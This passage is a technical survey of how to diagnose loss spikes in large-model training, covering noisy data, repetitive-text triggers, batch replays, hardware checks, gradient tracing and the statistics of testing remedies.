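Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random noise. No run collapsed. The loss on clean text was only 0.2% higher with 5% noise and about 1% higher with 20%, and it kept falling with longer training.

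Their explanation is that clean text and random noise never begin the same way, so a model can tell from the preceding tokens which it is reading. It can then learn to predict noise without changing its predictions for text. To test this, they replaced the uniform noise with noise concentrated on a narrower range of tokens, which is easier to predict. Their theory implied that this would raise the loss on clean text less, and it did.

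Zhang and colleagues found that noise from fewer tokens made training break down more often. This may not conflict with the result from Ru and colleagues, who measured how much quality a stable model loses. Noise that is easy to learn could still make attention logits grow.

The two studies also used different noise. Ru and colleagues drew theirs from the whole vocabulary, with about 100 tokens made more frequent, and their analysis treats it as separate sequences mixed in with the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues' most harmful noise used five tokens, inserted between the words of real documents. Their 540-million-parameter model didn't diverge in any of 20 runs even with 30% of this noise, which suggests that Ru and colleagues' smaller model, with at most 20% of a milder noise, should train without trouble. The earlier result is sound for the conditions it covers, but it doesn't show that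 noise is safe for a deep model with billions of parameters.

### Triggers and susceptible states

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every document contained noise, so no one batch could be responsible for a divergence. The noise altered the weights over hundreds of steps until training became fragile. Data can also be involved in a single spike, but a spike starts at a particular batch, so it is natural to suspect that batch.

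A trigger is the batch, or a few tokens in it, on which a spike starts. A susceptible state is a combination of parameters and optimizer averages in which such a batch can start a spike. A spike caused by the batch alone would recur whenever the model trained on that batch, while one caused by the state alone would occur at about the same time on any data.

Repetitive text is the best-documented trigger. When the OLMo team inspected the batches on which its models spiked, it found many documents with long repeated sequences. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the team removed every document in which a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row, and that its training code excluded any remaining sequences of this kind from the loss. This exclusion made gradient-norm spikes clearly rarer but did not eliminate them. It did not affect the norm's slow growth over the run, which therefore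 needs another explanation.

The same report gives three reasons why the repeated text can't be the whole cause. A sequence could produce a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data. It could also produce a spike in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. Finally, sequences linked to a spike also appeared in batches that caused none.

*OPEN-1B* suggests a similar trigger for its isolated jumps in gradient norm, batches with few distinct tokens, but claims only that the pattern is consistent with this explanation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* has a clearer case of data affecting the loss. Its pipeline sorted samples by a hash of their tokens, which put duplicates at roughly the same place in each of the 16 shards of a training phase, and the loss dipped briefly 16 times per phase. Dips or spikes that recur at regular intervals in the data are hard to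 explain by anything other than the data.

### Replaying the same batches

The most direct way to separate the effect of the batches from that of the model's state is to train on the same batches from a different checkpoint. Google's PaLM team had skipped some batches to get past spikes. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues recount that when the team trained on those batches from other checkpoints, the spikes did not recur.

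*K2-Horizon* contains a more detailed case from 2026. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The K2 Team resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike. So did four later resumes from the new run's checkpoint at step 199,500.

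The spikes began within a narrow range of steps, which points to a trigger in the data, assuming each replay used the same batches. After the deeper rollback, the run passed through that range cleanly, which shows that the trigger needed a particular state that had developed at some point in the 3,500 steps before the checkpoint. The new state was not much safer, since new spikes appeared about 300 steps later. Another group around step 200,520 led to more than forty restarts from a single checkpoint before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed the run to continue.

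The table sets out what each team saw when it changed the batches or the state.

| | Same data, different state | Different data, nearly the same state |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | No spike | No spike |
| K2-Horizon | No spike at that point, but others soon after | Not reported |
| OLMo | Sometimes no spike | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Not reported | Another spike soon after |

In PaLM, a spike seems to have required both particular data and a particular model state, since removing either one prevented it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a restart alone can make a spike disappear, as it did for Wang and colleagues. *Every FLOP Counts* likewise attributes spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimizer's state. Its training code skips the update when a spike occurs and randomly returns the same data to later batches, which makes sense only if the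 data itself is usable.

### Skipping batches and masking tokens

Chen and colleagues tested whether removing triggers is enough. In a 162-million-parameter model, they compared token losses with those of the preceding 256 steps to find the few tokens responsible for most of each fast spike, then left those tokens out of training. Masking as little as 0.2% of tokens eliminated the major spikes, but the training loss then fell more slowly. The mask probably also removed rare tokens that the model could still have learned from.

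Skipping whole batches only delayed the next spikes. The code skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps and restored the optimizer to one of its two previous states, but the mean output logit soon swung again. Learned gains in the normalisation layers had prevented such spikes with the same seeds, so the weakness probably lay in the model.

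These runs were much more fragile than normal runs. The masking test used a peak learning rate of 0.15, over 1,000 times that of the largest K2-Horizon model, and the models lacked learned gains. Nearly any batch may be able to start a spike in such a model. Skipping batches could work better in a run that is only briefly susceptible to spikes, which may be why it worked for PaLM.

Some spikes have no identifiable trigger. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes models, trained on molecules instead of ordinary text, whose loss jumped and did not recover without intervention. The researchers could not trace the jumps to particular training examples, and the jumps occurred with several random orderings of the data and with different tokenizers. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but training was then slower and ended at a higher loss.

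Skipping a batch is still a reasonable first response to an isolated spike, since it discards little data. If spikes soon return on different batches, removing more data is unlikely to help, and the team should look for what has made the model susceptible. Filtering repeated text from the whole corpus is worthwhile in either case, because it removes some of the text that can trigger spikes in a susceptible model.

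## Working from an alarm to a cause

Skipping a batch, lowering the learning rate or restarting can all get a run moving again without revealing what went wrong. Finding the cause takes a series of tests, and their order matters because some cost far more than others. Reading a log is almost free and recomputing one step from a checkpoint is cheap, but replaying thousands of steps ties up the whole cluster. A sensible order is:

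1. Save the checkpoints, the optimizer's state and the identity of recent batches.
2. Compare devices and search for infinite or invalid values.
3. Find the layers and parameter types with the largest gradients.
4. Read the measurement that separates each suspected cause from the others.
5. Replay the failure with one change at a time.

### Saving the evidence

The checkpoints needed to investigate an alarm can be deleted before anyone examines them. According to *K2-Horizon*, the training code saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but later deleted older ones, usually keeping only one per 5,000 steps. An investigator needs the last checkpoint before the alarm and several earlier ones, because the conditions for a spike can take thousands of steps to develop. Each checkpoint should hold the parameters, both of Adam's moving averages, and the run's positions in the learning-rate schedule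 and the data.

A replay is informative only if the resumed run really continues the original one. *Plumbline* (2026) tests training code for silent problems and counts 32 of them. In five, the resumed state differed from the checkpoint. The mismatches involved an embedding table split across devices and the counters that track a run's progress, including its place in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

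A team can check whether training resumes correctly from a checkpoint by restarting from a healthy stretch of the run and comparing the new losses with the logged ones. The first loss should match almost exactly, because the same parameters process the same batch before any update. If it doesn't, the data position or the weights are probably wrong. If the first loss matches but the next few clearly differ, the optimizer's state or the learning rate is more likely to be wrong.

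### Ruling out hardware and invalid values

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a fixed procedure for a loss that becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Engineers first run standard GPU and network tests. If these pass, every machine builds a reference model of the same type as the one in training, loads the same weights and performs one training step on the same input. The results must match bit for bit, and engineers remove any machine whose result differs. They retry the run and then roll it back only after these checks, and if it still fails, they use more elaborate replays.

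The same comparison is worth running after a finite spike, but a pass is less reassuring in that case because some defects appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads. One step on a reference model may not trigger them.

The log should also record each device's own loss and gradient norm before the devices combine their gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a single corrupted device can make the global gradient norm infinite, and clipping then discards every device's work for that step. They suggest running their fault detector on each device separately, which would also identify the faulty one, but their experiments used only one GPU. Comparing losses alone isn't enough, because a fault in the backward pass leaves that step's loss unchanged.

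The search for invalid values should cover the optimizer's averages as well as the parameters and gradients. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off clipping, one enormous gradient made Adam's second-moment estimate infinite. The update became zero and training stalled completely, even though the weights contained no invalid values.

### Locating the gradient: a worked example

Lu (2026), in *Mean Mode Screaming*, traces a gradient spike to its source in detail. The model is a diffusion transformer rather than a language model, and it generates images by removing noise. It has 400 layers and 5.45 billion parameters. Training could look stable for thousands of steps before the loss returned almost to its initial level within a few updates and stayed there.

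Lu's training code started a trace whenever the global gradient norm crossed a threshold. It recorded the loss and the gradient at the model's output on each GPU, searched the stored parameters for invalid values, and ranked gradient norms by layer and parameter type.

In one run, the alarm came at step 26,423. The losses on the eight GPUs had a standard deviation of at most 0.007, and the largest output gradients were nearly identical. This ruled out an unusual batch on one GPU and a sudden change in the weighting of the loss. The parameters contained no invalid values. These checks could have missed an error deeper in one GPU's backward pass, but the same failure occurred in several runs, so defective hardware is an unlikely cause.

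At the first warning, the largest gradients were spread over the embeddings, the final layer, and the attention and feed-forward matrices. As the spike grew, they concentrated in the matrices that write each layer's output into the residual stream, especially the attention output matrix. A team that saved only the first snapshot could easily have looked in the wrong place, so the trace should continue for several steps after the alarm.

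Lu then examined what kind of gradient these matrices received. The gradient of such a matrix is a sum over $T$ tokens. With $y_t$ as the matrix's input for token $t$ and $\delta_t$ as the gradient at its output, the sum splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, y_t^\top = T\,\bar\delta\,\bar y^\top + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde y_t^\top$$

Bars denote averages over the tokens, and tildes each token's difference from the average. The tokens' contributions largely cancel when the tokens differ, but add up when they become nearly alike, so the first part grows in proportion to $T$. At the spike, only the first part jumped. In another run, with 256 image tokens, the gradient norm of some of these matrices reached about 13 times the value expected for unrelated tokens, close to the maximum of 16.

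In response, Lu changed how each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so that the average over tokens had less influence. The change failed when Lu applied it only to attention in a 1,000-layer model. At step 7,415, the feed-forward output matrices had 14 of the 15 largest gradients, and over the next four steps the loss rose from about 0.81 to 2.12 on all 16 GPUs. Training stayed stable when Lu applied the change to both attention and the feed-forward parts.

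The largest gradient therefore shows where the fault emerges, which may not be where it originates. The global norm may also give little sign of a fault. In the failed run, it was only about 0.67 at the detected step, too low to trigger clipping at 1.0.

Lu's trace did not cover Adam's second-moment estimates, although the runs used $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which makes those estimates slow to reflect changes in the gradient. A lagging estimate is still an unlikely cause, because the failure also occurred with Muon, which keeps no such estimate for the matrices it updates. The failure may be specific to very deep models that normalise after each sub-layer, but a language-model team could use the same tracing method.

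### Signatures by cause

The table combines the signatures from the earlier tests. Cells marked (S) are based on a single study, and those marked (I) are based on inference.

| Cause | Gradient norm before and at onset | Where it is largest | Separating measurement | Confirming replay | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention logit growth | Can rise, fall or stay level (I), then become enormous without clipping (S) | Query and key matrices of a few heads (I) | Largest logit per head, rising with query and key norms | Cap the logits (S) | QK-norm or QK-Clip |
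| Output logit growth | Global norm can stay normal (I); final layer's norm can rise well before the loss (S) | Final layer (S) | Mean logit far larger than the spread of the logits (S) | Compute the final layer in FP32 (S) | z-loss or mean-centring |
| Lagging second-moment estimate | Falls in some layers, then jumps (S) | Layers where it had fallen (I) | Squared gradients well below Adam's estimate, then above it (I) | Lower $\beta_2$ from before the gradients shrank (I) | Lower $\beta_2$ |
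| Rounding errors in attention | Normal, then up to a thousandfold growth after the loss has worsened (S) | Attention in one or two layers (I) | Norm falls sharply when a precise backward pass recomputes it (S) | Precise attention in the affected layers | Corrected attention kernel |
| Router collapse | Not established | Not established | Falling routing entropy per token (S) | Stronger balancing loss (I) | Balancing loss or lower learning rate (S) |
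| Noisy data | No known threshold | Not established | Largest attention logit of 1,800 to 4,000 at step 1,000, without QK-norm (S) | Clean text, same learning rate (I) | Clean data, or QK-norm (S) |
| Too high a learning rate | Can shrink in early layers (S); no known threshold | Not established | Largest attention logit above 4,000 at step 1,000, without QK-norm (S) | Same text, lower learning rate (I) | Lower learning rate or longer warmup |
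| Faulty hardware | Normal, then a sudden jump, sometimes to infinity (S) | Depends on the fault (I) | Devices disagree on the same input | Same step on another machine | Remove the machine |

The gradient-norm columns have the weakest evidence in the table, because nearly every entry rests on one study or on inference. They are useful for choosing which measurement to check first, but they are not enough to establish the cause.

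One run can also match two rows. Rounding errors in attention's backward pass can increase the attention logits, so a team that finds large logits should recompute the backward pass on a saved checkpoint before capping them. Lu's failure matches no row, so the trace is worth running even when one of the listed causes seems obvious.

### Replaying with one change

Each replay should start from a saved checkpoint and differ from the original run in one respect.

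| Change | What it suggests if the spike disappears |
|---|---|
| None | Tiny numerical differences can prevent the spike |
| Different batches around the onset | The spike needs those batches |
| Earlier checkpoint, same batches | The spike needs the later state |
| Adam's averages reset | The spike needs the optimizer's state |
| One suspected cause removed, such as uncapped attention logits | That cause may be responsible |

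The unchanged replay is essential because it shows how often the spike returns without any intervention. Teams that reset Adam's averages usually add a new warmup too, which lowers the learning rate and could prevent a spike by itself. A fair test compares the reset with a replay that has the same warmup but keeps the old averages.

One replay with a remedy and one without are rarely enough to show whether the remedy works. Zhang and colleagues trained four 1.3-billion-parameter models on identical data with different seeds, and two of the runs diverged. If a team's replays also fail half the time and its remedy does nothing, there is a 25% chance that only the untreated replay fails and the remedy appears to work. With three replays of each kind, the chance that all three untreated replays fail and all three treated ones succeed is 1.6%.

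More generally, if the spike returns in a fraction $p$ of unchanged replays, a useless remedy produces $n$ clean replays in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The next table shows how many clean replays it takes to bring this probability below 5%.

| Share of unchanged replays that spike | Chance that one clean replay is luck | Clean replays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 17% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
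| 36% | 64% | 7 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |

These replays can be short if the spike begins soon after a checkpoint. At the batch size of the largest K2-Horizon model, a 50-step replay uses about 1.7 billion tokens, so seven replays use a tenth as many tokens as a 3,500-step rollback.

### K2-Horizon's spikes near step 199,555

The K2 Team ran many such replays without planning an experiment. After the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, the run resumed repeatedly from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within five steps of each other.

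Coincidence can't explain this. Even at a high estimate of the run's overall spike rate (0.13% per step), a spike would begin within a given five-step range only about 0.6% of the time. Something in the checkpoint or the batches that followed made a spike very likely. Chance still played a part, since one of the six attempts passed without a spike.

The repeated spikes don't show whether the data or the model's state caused them, because every attempt started from the same state and presumably used the same batches. The rollback to step 196,000 is more informative because it gave the model a new state at step 199,500. Five of the six attempts from the old state spiked, compared with none of the five from the new state (the run itself and four later resumes). If the state made no difference, all five spikes would fall among the first six attempts only 1.3% of the time.

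This figure makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because all five clean passes came from one rollback and so tested only one new state. Nobody repeated the rollback to step 196,000, so it is unclear whether retraining those 3,500 steps reliably avoids the dangerous state or did so by luck.

The role of the data is also unclear. The narrow range of onsets suggests that particular batches triggered the spike, but a deteriorating model might also fail about 40 steps after the checkpoint whatever data it trains on. The original run's jump came at least 13 steps later than the onsets in the replays, which is hard to explain by a single bad batch unless the original spike began before the jump. Resuming from the old checkpoint with different batches would have tested whether the data caused the spike.

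The replays also did not show whether the weights or Adam's averages made the state dangerous, or whether the spikes would have passed on their own. In one attempt, the loss exceeded 9 at step 199,540 and the run stopped three steps later.

The problem soon returned, and the run needed more than forty further resumes and another rollback to get past step 200,520. The model was evidently still fragile, and the deeper rollbacks had delayed the problem without removing its cause.

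### The restart rules

Many of these restarts were automatic. The K2 Team's monitor restarted the run if ten consecutive losses exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. A looser test, which required five consecutive losses above 0.95 and at least one above 0.99, only sent a notification.

The run then resumed from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step $t$:

$$t_{\text{resume}} = 250\left\lfloor \frac{t}{250} \right\rfloor$$

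After a spike was first flagged at step 199,540, the run restarted from step 199,500. Such a short rewind works well if the spike was mostly chance, but it leaves the model in nearly the same state. If that state caused the spike, the spike is likely to return.

*K2-Horizon* says the lack of a limit on repeated resumes is deliberate, because repeated failures show engineers which checkpoint is suspect. Engineers need far fewer than forty failures for that. If each resume had a 50% chance of succeeding, five in a row would fail only 3% of the time, so a limit of five would be enough to call in an engineer.

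A more serious weakness is that the thresholds are fixed loss values. Near the end of the first training phase, the loss averaged 0.88, below the 0.97 floor. Over the first 100 steps of the second phase, which used a different data mix, it averaged 1.10. With the old settings, most ordinary losses would have exceeded the floor, and one noisy value above 1.2 could have triggered a restart. By the last stage of post-training, the same thresholds would have been too high, because the loss was below 0.5 and could have doubled without reaching the floor.

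The K2 Team's robust z-score would adapt without retuning, but it would take time to do so after a change of data because its window covers about 2,400 steps in the second phase.

### Why a successful remedy does not identify the cause

Some loss spikes end on their own, so a run's recovery after a change doesn't prove that the change removed the cause. All the loss spikes in the *COPUS* experiments recovered within a few steps without any intervention, so any change made during a spike would have seemed to work.

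Even a remedy that really stops a failure may work for several causes. For two possible causes $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives the odds after a stable replay:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{stable})}{P(B \mid \text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid A)}{P(\text{stable} \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both causes make a stable replay equally likely, the result doesn't change their relative odds. QK-norm, for example, stopped every noise-induced divergence in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and also stabilised Wortsman and colleagues' models at very high learning rates. A team whose run recovers after adding QK-norm still doesn't know whether to clean its data or lower its learning rate.

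Replaying with clean text at the same learning rate is more informative. Suppose the replay is stable 95% of the time if noise is the cause, but 30% of the time if the learning rate is too high. One stable replay then multiplies the odds in favour of noise by about three, and two multiply them by about ten.

Clipping is an even less specific test than QK-norm. Wang and colleagues' adaptive version suppressed spikes whether they came from a large $\beta_2$, a small $\epsilon$ or low-precision normalisation. A lower learning rate also helps with most of the causes in the table. According to *COPUS*, the team that trained Meta's language model OPT lowered the rate before restarting after instabilities. Lowering the rate is reasonable when the aim is to save a run, but it does little to identify the cause.

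A change that only delays a failure can also be mistaken for a fix. When Lu halved the learning rate, the model trained well past the point where it had failed at the full rate, but eventually failed in the same way. A team that stopped monitoring the run after 20,000 steps would have concluded that the lower rate had solved the problem.

Better results after a change don't prove that it fixed the cause either. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues raised AdamW's $\beta_1$ to 0.99 for the final layer and recovered much of the improvement in loss they had seen from training that layer by gradient descent with momentum. But at the highest learning rate, every version that used AdamW on the final layer still failed.

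A failed remedy can sometimes help identify a cause more than a successful one. Clipping the gradient norm at 1.0 did not prevent the collapse Lu describes, because clipping shrinks both parts of the gradient by the same factor, so the harmful part still dominates. This failure is evidence that occasional oversized gradients don't fully explain the collapse.

The most informative successful changes are those that would make no difference in exact arithmetic, such as mean-centring the output embeddings or recomputing attention's backward pass more precisely. If either one stabilises repeated replays while the unchanged replays keep failing, rounding errors almost certainly contributed to the failure.
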